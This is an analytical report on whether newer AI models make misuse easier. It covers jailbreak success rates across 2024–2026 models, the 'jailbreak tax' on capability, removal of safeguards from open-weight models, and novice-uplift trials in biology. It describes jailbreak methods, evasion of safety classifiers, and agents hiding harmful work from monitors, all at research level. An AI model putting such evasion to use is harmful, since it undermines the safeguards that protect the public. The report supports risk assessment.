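Playing Go is a different problem from refusing harmful requests, and KataGo's developers had no reason to expect such an attack. But the case shows that finding a weakness can take more resources than using it. Researchers needed a purpose-built program and a lot of computation to find this one, after which a person far weaker than KataGo could exploit it if they were willing to study.

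### Measurements from 2026

The systems in the studies by Panfilov and the institute are now at least a year old. The *AI Security Leaderboard* offers a more controlled comparison for July 2026, because FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks against every model. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random from known parts, and one experienced attacker assembled the other 500. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random candidates and 385 of the attacker's were universal jailbreaks in at least one field. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. None of the candidates was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

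All four were their makers' flagship models at the time, and no plausible difference in intelligence could explain such a sharp split. The *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its comparison of two Grok versions supports this explanation. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, which include chemical weapons and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A general gain in capability would be unlikely to protect only biology.

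FAR.AI tried only jailbreaks fixed in advance and left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so a clean result doesn't show that a model would resist such attacks. GPT-5.5 also came through the test, with no universal jailbreak found among a large stock of ready-made candidates. But the institute's experts built a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

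Those specialists also use their own software, so six hours of their work is very different from six hours of an amateur typing prompts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending a model thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed.

OpenAI's next release shows how much more effort defenders now put in than attackers. According to *GPT-5.6*, the model's system card, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even so, the security vendor Penligent reports from the same system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI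 Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted everything in FAR.AI's test.

These newer times give no sign that the fortyfold increase has continued, but they can't show that progress has stopped, because they concern cyberattacks and the earlier times concerned biology.

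*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a newer model is harder to get past. It compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An open-weight AI model attacked each of them with the same 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful. Two families of attack were used on all three models: a step-by-step search that adapts to the target's replies, and a single attempt at persuasion.

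| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of step-by-step search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success of one-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

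Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then got worse with Fable 5.1. Part of the change, as the bottom half of the table shows, is that Fable 5 often gave no reply at all, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that received a reply, step-by-step search worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and only somewhat better on Fable 5.1. For persuasion, however, the large difference between the two Fable models remains.

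The size of that difference is uncertain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so a better attacker may account for some of the increase. But the two attackers were similar in size and came from the same family. A stronger attacker should also have raised success everywhere, yet Fable 5.1 resisted step-by-step attacks on child safety considerably better than Fable 5 did. Franco therefore defends the direction of the result but not the size of the increase. Nobody has rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would show how much of the increase came from the change of attacker.

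Even with that doubt, the result is some evidence against the forecast of steady decline. The attackers were small open-weight models, far less capable than their targets, and the curve predicts that such attackers succeed less often with each new release. Gleave suggested in 2024 that jailbreaks that socially engineer a model might become more effective as models grow more capable, because the models pick up more misleading patterns from their training data. One point release is too little evidence to confirm this. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic made the new model less inclined to refuse and, in doing so, made it less resistant to attack, which would fit its higher share of replies.

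Cybersecurity was an exception. The two attacks together succeeded on 9.24% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but on 0.28% of those to Fable 5 and 1.17% of those to Fable 5.1. Anthropic had invested heavily in this field and built dedicated cyber classifiers for Fable 5, so Fable 5.1 mostly kept that protection.

### Well-defended, poorly defended and open-weight systems

So whether the first premise holds depends less on how capable the new model is than on who made it and how they released it.

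The person with ten hours is much less likely to get past a well-defended model than a few years ago, at least when seeking help with biology or another closely guarded subject. Here the first premise mostly fails for an amateur but still holds for an expert. It may also hold for an amateur who obtains an expert's jailbreak before the company fixes the flaw. Protection is weaker outside the guarded subjects. Davies reports that getting past the safeguards took ten minutes for other kinds of harm, on the same model that took five hours for biology.

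The institute points out that a very capable model may be able to follow a conversation that the weaker model monitoring it does not understand. A company that upgrades its main model but not its monitor could therefore make its product easier to attack.

At poorly defended companies, the newer model offers little extra resistance. Davies estimates that jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes on one provider's latest model and five hours on another's, and some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic methods that anyone can look up. Grok 4.5 was no harder to jailbreak than the older Grok 4.3 in four of five fields. In these cases the person with ten hours can get past both the old model and the new one, so the first premise holds. The *AI Security Leaderboard* also warns that people stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. Their practical chance of a bypass is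 therefore their chance against the weakest safeguards on any model good enough for their purpose.

The premise that the same person can get past a stronger model holds almost completely for open-weight models. Panfilov and colleagues had to remove the safeguards from all 22 models they used as attackers before their experiment, and they did it on a single computer with eight graphics chips. The models' exam scores changed by at most four percentage points. The larger models lost their safeguards more easily than the smaller ones, and the very smallest were the most difficult because they often produced gibberish afterwards.

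## Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

A model that has stopped refusing may still give poor answers. If a jailbreak made a new model no more capable than an old one, the person with ten hours would gain nothing from using the new model. The second premise is that most of the ability survives, and the evidence for it has become much stronger since 2024. Early studies found that many jailbreaks made a model's answers much worse. In a 2026 study, the best jailbreak barely reduced the strongest model's performance, at least on exam questions.

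### Compliance and usefulness

Researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well, and score both:

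score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. An answer full of nonsense scores zero, the same as a refusal. Compared with five people's ratings of 1,361 answers, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and the new score overrated them by 0.01.

The team then ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks reduce ability. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Jailbreaks can't make such a model more willing, so any change in its answers must come from a change in ability. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to damage the answers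 most.

Jailbreak evaluations still often count unworkable answers as successes. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used an AI system to check each step of an answer against web sources and judge whether the steps were in a workable order. On three of four public test sets, 22% to 51% of the sampled answers that had been counted as successes failed these checks. Success rates like those in the previous section may therefore overstate how often an attacker gets instructions that work.

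### How researchers measure the loss

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal performance that is lost when it is jailbroken. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced the term and this formula:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues measure the "jailbreak tax", the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a tax of 25%. They leave out questions that the model still refuses, so refusals don't count as lost ability.

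The formula requires questions that a model refuses and that have a known correct answer. Truly harmful questions rarely qualify, because judging an answer such as a weapon design takes an expert. The team therefore made models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Llama models to decline maths or biology questions, and they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse.

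Of the eight kinds of jailbreak tested, some barely reduced a model's accuracy, while the worst removed up to 92% of its accuracy in maths. Jailbreaks that succeeded equally often could still differ greatly in how much accuracy they removed. One simple jailbreak fully restored normal performance, so the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from the training or instructions that made the models refuse.

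These results suggested that safeguards could give some protection even when they fail. Better safeguards force attackers to use more elaborate jailbreaks, which limits misuse if those jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still found large losses when they tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test GPQA, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four possible answers. But the difference between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find others that preserve more ability.

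### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five Claude models

Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that the tax shrinks as models improve. Anthropic's researchers collected 28 jailbreaks. Over half came from outsiders who had attacked the company's safeguards for a reward, and the rest came from expert testers and published research. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to five multiple-choice tests of biology and related science. The questions were harmless, so wrong answers mostly reflected lost ability rather than refusals.

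The team tested five Claude models, and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, a second time at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. For each jailbreak, they tried ten wordings of the questions and kept the best result, since an attacker would also look for the wording that works best. The average scores below are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Normal score | Jailbroken score | Mean tax |
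|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The last column is the average of the taxes on the five tests, so it differs slightly from the tax calculated from the two average scores. At maximum thinking effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

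Most of its remaining tax came from one test on cloning DNA, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average tax on the other four tests was about 3.5%. The cloning test seems to have only 33 questions, so one more correct answer would raise the normal score by three points. This makes the average tax of 7.7% across all five tests less precise than it looks.

The formula probably understates the contrast between weak and strong models, because it counts lucky guesses as ability. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5's score fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a tax of 39%. Guessing alone would score 25%, and if only the points above that are counted, the tax rises to 64%. The same correction raises the tax for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort only from 5.5% to 7.6%.

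Jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. Across all the models, the average tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests memory of facts. To estimate how much reasoning each test needs, the researchers compared the models' normal scores with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added 25 points on GPQA Diamond and only one on WMDP Bio. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they had just five tests. The amount of text that jailbreaks add may also matter. They added by far the most on the cloning test, which had a higher average tax than GPQA Diamond.

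The researchers think stronger models lose less ability because they are better at working out what the attacker is asking. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request to get it past safeguards, so the model has to decipher it before it can answer. Haiku 4.5 often failed to do this, while Opus 4.5 understood several disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 had not. In the transcripts the team examined, understanding the request correlated strongly with answering correctly (*r* = 0.79). Jailbreaks without such a disguise mostly caused little loss of ability from Sonnet 4 onwards. The researchers also suspect that handling a disguise takes up capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning, but they didn't test this.

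The strongest attack in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that Davies and colleagues published in February 2026. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking effort. The researchers also used it to send 25 harmful biology requests to each of the three models that Anthropic's classifiers protect, and 92% to 100% got through. The next strongest attack got up to 84% through, and the model lost 10% to 14% of its ability. Versions of Boundary Point Jailbreaking that evaded the classifiers better did no more damage to the answers, which is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks limit their own harm by weakening the model.

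Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past the current classifiers, so the averages in the table mostly describe attacks that no longer work on protected models. How much ability the model loses for a given attacker depends only on the jailbreak that attacker has. The person with ten hours lacks the resources to run the strongest attack. Unless someone shares a working version, they will have to use a jailbreak that fails more often or weakens the model more.

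### How a shrinking tax compounds

Suppose an old model normally scores 60 on some measure of ability and a new one scores 80. The numbers are invented, but the taxes are those of Haiku 4.5 and of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort:

old model: 60 × (1 − 0.331) ≈ 40

new model: 80 × (1 − 0.077) ≈ 74

Normal ability rises by a third, while jailbroken ability rises by 84%. Jailbroken ability rises more because the share of ability that survives a jailbreak also grows, to 1.38 times its old size, and 1.33 × 1.38 is about 1.84. The real averages in the table are similar. From the weakest model to the strongest, normal scores rise by 37% and jailbroken scores by 87%.

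Damage grows faster than capability if the jailbreak tax (the share of its ability a model loses when jailbroken) shrinks as models improve, the rest of the working formula stays the same, and damage is proportional to the ability that remains. Exam scores can't establish that last condition, and a few extra points might matter a great deal for one kind of harm and hardly at all for another.

This extra growth has a limit. Once the tax is down to 7.7%, removing the rest would raise jailbroken ability by only 8%. Once the tax is gone, jailbroken ability can grow only as fast as normal ability. An attacker whose jailbreak barely reduced the old model's ability would not see this extra growth.

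In this example, the tax would have to rise from 33% to 50% to cancel out the improvement, because half of 80 is again 40. With a constant tax, jailbroken models would stay behind normal ones but improve at the same rate.

### Other model families

Anthropic's researchers expect the same trend in other companies' models, but earlier evidence suggests otherwise. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that jailbreaking reduced the largest model's ability about as much as it reduced that of the smaller ones. The loss also did not clearly increase when they moved from school maths to harder competition problems.

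The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the disagreement. The jailbreaks that reduced ability most in the Llama tests used another AI model to rewrite the request, and a more capable target can't recover details lost in the rewriting. Nikolić and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the rewriting model not to change the question, so it is probably not the whole explanation. In the Claude study, the jailbreaks disguised the question but kept all of it, so a capable enough model could recover it. Anthropic's team also tried ten wordings for every jailbreak. More capable models may therefore lose less ability when a jailbreak makes a request hard to read, but not when it loses the request's details.

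The closest thing to a replication on models other than Claude is *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attack that involves retraining the model. After the attack, Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters kept 89% and 91% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, while those with 4 and 8 billion kept 55% and 53%. These percentages overstate how much ability the small models kept, because their final scores of 21.6% and 23.7% were no better than guessing. Larger models lost less, as in the Claude results, but the pattern looks more like a threshold than a steady decline. Jerry Wei of Anthropic worked on both studies, so the trend still lacks an independent replication.

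Attackers can choose how to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the choice affects how much ability the model keeps. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All three made the models comply with almost any harmful request. On five standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the gentlest method lowered the average score by about 1% for Qwen and not at all for Llama, while the harshest lowered it by 6% for Qwen and 26% for Llama. An attacker who picks a gentle method, or downloads a model that someone else has altered in that way, therefore gets a model that keeps almost all of its ability.

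One of the methods also made models claim to have completed actions they couldn't perform and make up information about things that don't exist. Those tests didn't detect this side effect.

### Agents

An agent works through many steps, so a jailbreak has more opportunities to disrupt it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found little sign of this. It gave agents with simulated tools 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport. On the tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9%. But the tasks were fairly easy, and the test used one simple jailbreak that didn't have to hide anything from a classifier.

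Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also used a harder test, giving 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse. When a jailbreak relied on disguise, the researchers told the agent to keep its work disguised throughout, because a monitor would notice harmful work in plain text. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced this by 40% on average, to about 35%, with losses from each jailbreak ranging from under 2% to over 75%. The same model had lost between 8% and 15% on the exam questions.

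The researchers call this result preliminary, and the true loss of ability could be larger or smaller. The agents left between a quarter and three quarters of their work in plain text, where a real monitor would have caught them, so an agent that stayed hidden might perform even worse. But the jailbreaks were made for chat and only roughly adapted to agents. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced performance much more here than on the exams, apparently because it distracted the agent from its instructions. An attacker who prepared it for agents would probably lose less of the model's ability.

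If the 40% loss held, an attacker would get 48 from the new model in the worked example instead of 74. That is only 20% more than the old model's 40, a smaller rise than in normal ability. But the figure of 40 relies on a tax measured on exams, and the old model might lose even more than a third of its ability as an agent. If both models lost 40%, jailbroken ability would rise by a third, from 36 to 48, the same proportion as normal ability. A lasting tax of this size would therefore delay attackers without stopping their progress. They would have to wait for a model that scores 100 to match what a legitimate user got from the old model.

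The delay may also be temporary. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents within days. This shows how quickly experts can adapt a jailbreak, but not how well the jailbroken agent worked. Anthropic's researchers advise against assuming in a risk assessment that a jailbreak makes a model less capable, unless someone has measured the loss for that particular model, jailbreak and task.

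### Harmless questions as a stand-in

The Claude results also depend on the assumption that a jailbreak reduces the quality of harmful answers as much as harmless ones. That may not be true, because models sometimes respond to a dangerous request with an answer that looks harmful but contains deliberate mistakes. If a jailbroken model did this only for dangerous requests, it would appear to lose no ability on a biology exam, but the instructions it gave an attacker would not work.

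Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers that models had produced after choosing this kind of deception over a refusal. Five existing methods for judging jailbreaks counted 57% to 96% of them as successes, and the team's own step-by-step check still counted 42%. Some of the answers may have been accurate, since nobody verified that each contained a mistake. An expert might spot any mistakes, but the person with ten hours and no training probably wouldn't.

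## Whether a person without expertise can use what a stronger model offers

The third premise is that a person of fixed skill can use a stronger model's extra ability. In trials on written biology tasks, novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet. But in the largest laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished.

Two measures help compare such results. Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the other tools available. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do alone and what a given person gets out of it. Both can be large at once, because a novice can gain a lot from a model and still get much less out of it than it can do alone.

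### When skill limits the model's value and when the model replaces it

A learner driver gains little from a faster car, because their own driving limits their speed. A taxi passenger benefits from a better driver even if the passenger can't drive. Economists would call the learner's skill a complement to the car, and the taxi driver a substitute for the passenger's skill.

Let *M* be the ability that a model keeps after a jailbreak, and *U* the part of it that the attacker can use. If the model complements skill, *U* = min(*M*, *K*), where *K* is the most this person can get out of any model. Once *M* passes *K*, further increases in *M* only widen the elicitation gap, *M* − *U*. If the model substitutes for skill, *U* = *M*, with no cap. There are also cases in between, such as a person who always gets about half of *M*.

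In the previous section's worked example, jailbroken ability rose from 40 with the old model to 74 with the new one. Suppose the attacker could reach 10 with other tools, and the rest of the working formula stays the same. Damage then grows in proportion to the gain over 10:

| Case | Usable ability, old model | Usable ability, new model | Gain over other tools | Change in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
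| Skill caps it at 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 → 20 | none |
| Skill caps it at 50 | 40 | 50 | 30 → 40 | +33% |
| Person gets half | 20 | 37 | 10 → 27 | +170% |
| Model replaces skill | 40 | 74 | 30 → 64 | +113% |

The person who can use half of what the model offers has the largest percentage increase in damage only because they started just above what other tools offer. Damage grows most in absolute terms when the model replaces skill.

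The cap depends on the model and the task as well as the person. A user needs less expertise if the model prompts for missing details, explains its answer in plain language or detects a mistake in a photograph, so *K* can rise even if the user learns nothing. Someone with no training can submit text that a model wrote, but they have to do physical laboratory work, such as pipetting, themselves.

### Written tasks

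*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), is the broadest trial of written and computer-based work. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Ten, from fields such as philosophy and political science, answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had a scientific background and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without. Everyone could search the internet, and people working with AI could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

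Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were roughly 3.4 times as accurate as those without (over 17% versus about 5%). They report the difference as 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

Novices scored 27.7% on a virology troubleshooting test with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2% without AI. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the three other test sets that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

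AI did not help on one of the eight test sets, a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task, and suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding information. Some models also refused to help with the task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

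Although the uplift was large, novices using AI often did worse than a model on its own. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that the best model scored alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, they scored 42.2%, about 70% of the best model's 60.5%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since novices couldn't know in advance which model would do best. On a test about human pathogens, their score was almost exactly the same as the average model's.

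The participants beat every model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% against the best model's 21.1%. But a few participants had found these questions posted in full online, which may have helped.

The novices seem to have lost points by trusting the models too little. Those who deferred more to the models' answers tended to do better, and 83% of the people with AI tried to check its output. So on tasks that end in a written answer, part of the elicitation gap could close without users learning any biology. They would only need to be told that copying the model's answer usually works better than relying on their own judgement, which is far easier to pass on than a specialist's training.

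However, copying is risky when errors matter. Novices using AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. That accuracy is good on a hard exam, but someone whose plan fails if any step is wrong needs to know which answers to discard.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. With AI, their odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on the rate without AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 34%. If 50% had succeeded, it would be 82%.

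### Laboratory tasks

A good protocol is only useful to someone who can carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half had access to the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what novices could do with the main safeguards removed.

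The participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received no instructions beyond safety training, a short course on using AI and a statement of each task's goal. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

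Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so based on these figures alone, AI could have been a large disadvantage or a considerable benefit.

Too few participants finished for a trial of this size to show reliably whether AI helped. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

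After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. AI makes success on a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that it helps at all is about 85%. The trial used models from the same period as Zhang and colleagues' study, in which accuracy more than tripled, so the effect is probably smaller because the trial tested laboratory work rather than written answers.

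AI helped more with the early stages than with finishing. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might succeed with more time, but the trial can't show that.

Participants seem to have faced two obstacles, judging from their chat logs. In a DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices rarely knew enough to notice. A better model could remove that obstacle. Participants also had trouble handling equipment and judging by eye whether cells were healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

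People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less. In the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Both results are weak evidence about whether using a model more affects success, since people may ask more questions because they are diligent or because they are stuck.

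A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests a benefit. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

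After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes in total. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the other group, although the successes they describe add up to two. They also let an expert help anyone who got stuck, so the trial didn't measure what novices can do alone. They present it as a pilot and draw no firm conclusion about the size of the effect.

The laboratory trials make a modest benefit from the models of 2025 likely and a very large one unlikely. They don't rule out a larger benefit from today's models. Claude Opus 4.6 later answered 97% of the questions correctly on a test of DNA cloning, so the advice that misled novices in 2025 may have improved a great deal. Novices' lack of practice would still be a problem. About one in seventeen participants in the Active Site trial finished. All of them had up to 156 hours in a laboratory that someone else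 had equipped, while the person with ten hours has neither that much time nor such a laboratory.

### Similar people with successive models

To test the third premise directly, researchers would randomly assign equally skilled people to an old model, a new model or no model, and give them all the same task. They would also run each model alone on the task to measure the elicitation gap. If the group with the new model outperformed the group with the old one by as much as the new model alone outperformed the old model alone, skill would not be limiting what people gained from the better model.

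Such a trial is hard to keep up to date. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, an organiser of the Active Site trial notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. The organiser suggests running a continuous trial that recruits new participants as companies release new models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the cost of such trials is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there.

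The closest evidence comes from system cards, the test reports companies publish with their models. Anthropic began publishing comparisons between Claude 4 models in May 2025, and its cards for the Mythos models describe further trials with people. Participants who tested Opus 4 and Mythos Preview used versions without the usual safeguards.

| Model on the card | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
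| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Novices, in groups of 8–10 | Written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, up to two days | Average score of 25% with the internet only, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with PhDs, in groups of 6–12 | Written laboratory protocol for a virus, 16 hours | Out of 18 possible fatal mistakes, an average of 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview |
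| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert | Plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease, 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert | Same as for Mythos 5 | Specialist teams slightly ahead of generalist teams |

The rows don't form a single trend, because Anthropic changed the participants, the task and the scoring from card to card. Only comparisons within a card are evidence of how a better model affects similar people.

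The clearest comparison comes from the Opus 4 trial. Novices who used Opus 4 scored 63%, and those who used Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42%. These scores were 2.53 and 1.70 times that of the group with only the internet. For Sonnet 3.7, an older model tested in a previous round, Anthropic puts the figure at 1.53 under the newer scoring rules. The gain therefore rose with each stronger model, as the third premise predicts. But the groups were small, and the margins of error for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 overlap slightly. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

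The trial for Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, comes closer to the ideal because it compares three successive models, though with trained biologists instead of novices. Anthropic found that people made the fewest fatal mistakes with Mythos Preview, but more with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With about ten people in each group, the worse result for Opus 4.6 may also be due to chance. The trial is some evidence that people of similar skill produce better work with a much better model, but not that every new release helps them.

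The exercises for Mythos 5 and 5.1 compared specialists with generalists, both using the same new model. No group used an older model, so the exercises show how far AI can replace specialist knowledge but not how much a new model adds.

A higher score on a written plan does not necessarily mean more damage. If a single critical mistake ruins the result, reducing the number of such mistakes from seven to four does not make the plan work. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical mistake, and nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol.

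Success could still come suddenly. Suppose each of the 18 possible mistakes is equally likely and independent. An average of 6.6 mistakes then gives about a 0.03% chance of making none, because (1 − 6.6/18)^18 ≈ 0.0003. An average of 4.3 gives about 0.7%, and an average of 1.8, below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, gives 15%. Real mistakes are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but steady progress on a test can still make hardly any difference to the chance of success for several generations of models and then a large one. The calculation also covers only the written protocol, which someone would still have to carry out.

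### Agents that do the work

In most of these trials, a person asked questions and then acted on the answers. An agent that carries out the whole task requires less of its user, who has to state a goal and recognise whether the agent has reached it but doesn't have to understand the steps in between.

In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent on the same task, with more tools than the biologists had. The agent averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who worked with the model. The biologists, who had doctorates, therefore did no better on average than the agent alone, and someone without a doctorate could have started the agent just as well. This comes close to the model replacing skill. But each of the agent's protocols contained three to five fatal mistakes, which an untrained user would probably not have found.

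Anthropic gives a more recent example in its announcement of Mythos 5. With "only high-level human input", the model built a smaller AI system for a problem in computational biology, and that system outperformed one recently published in *Science*. But whoever provided the input may have known a lot about which problem to choose and what a good solution would look like.

Agents are well suited to software because they can usually find out quickly whether a program works. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again without asking anyone. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete on their own grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, measured by how long a human expert would need, and doubled in length roughly every eight months. The user's instruction doesn't have to become longer or more expert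 as the task grows.

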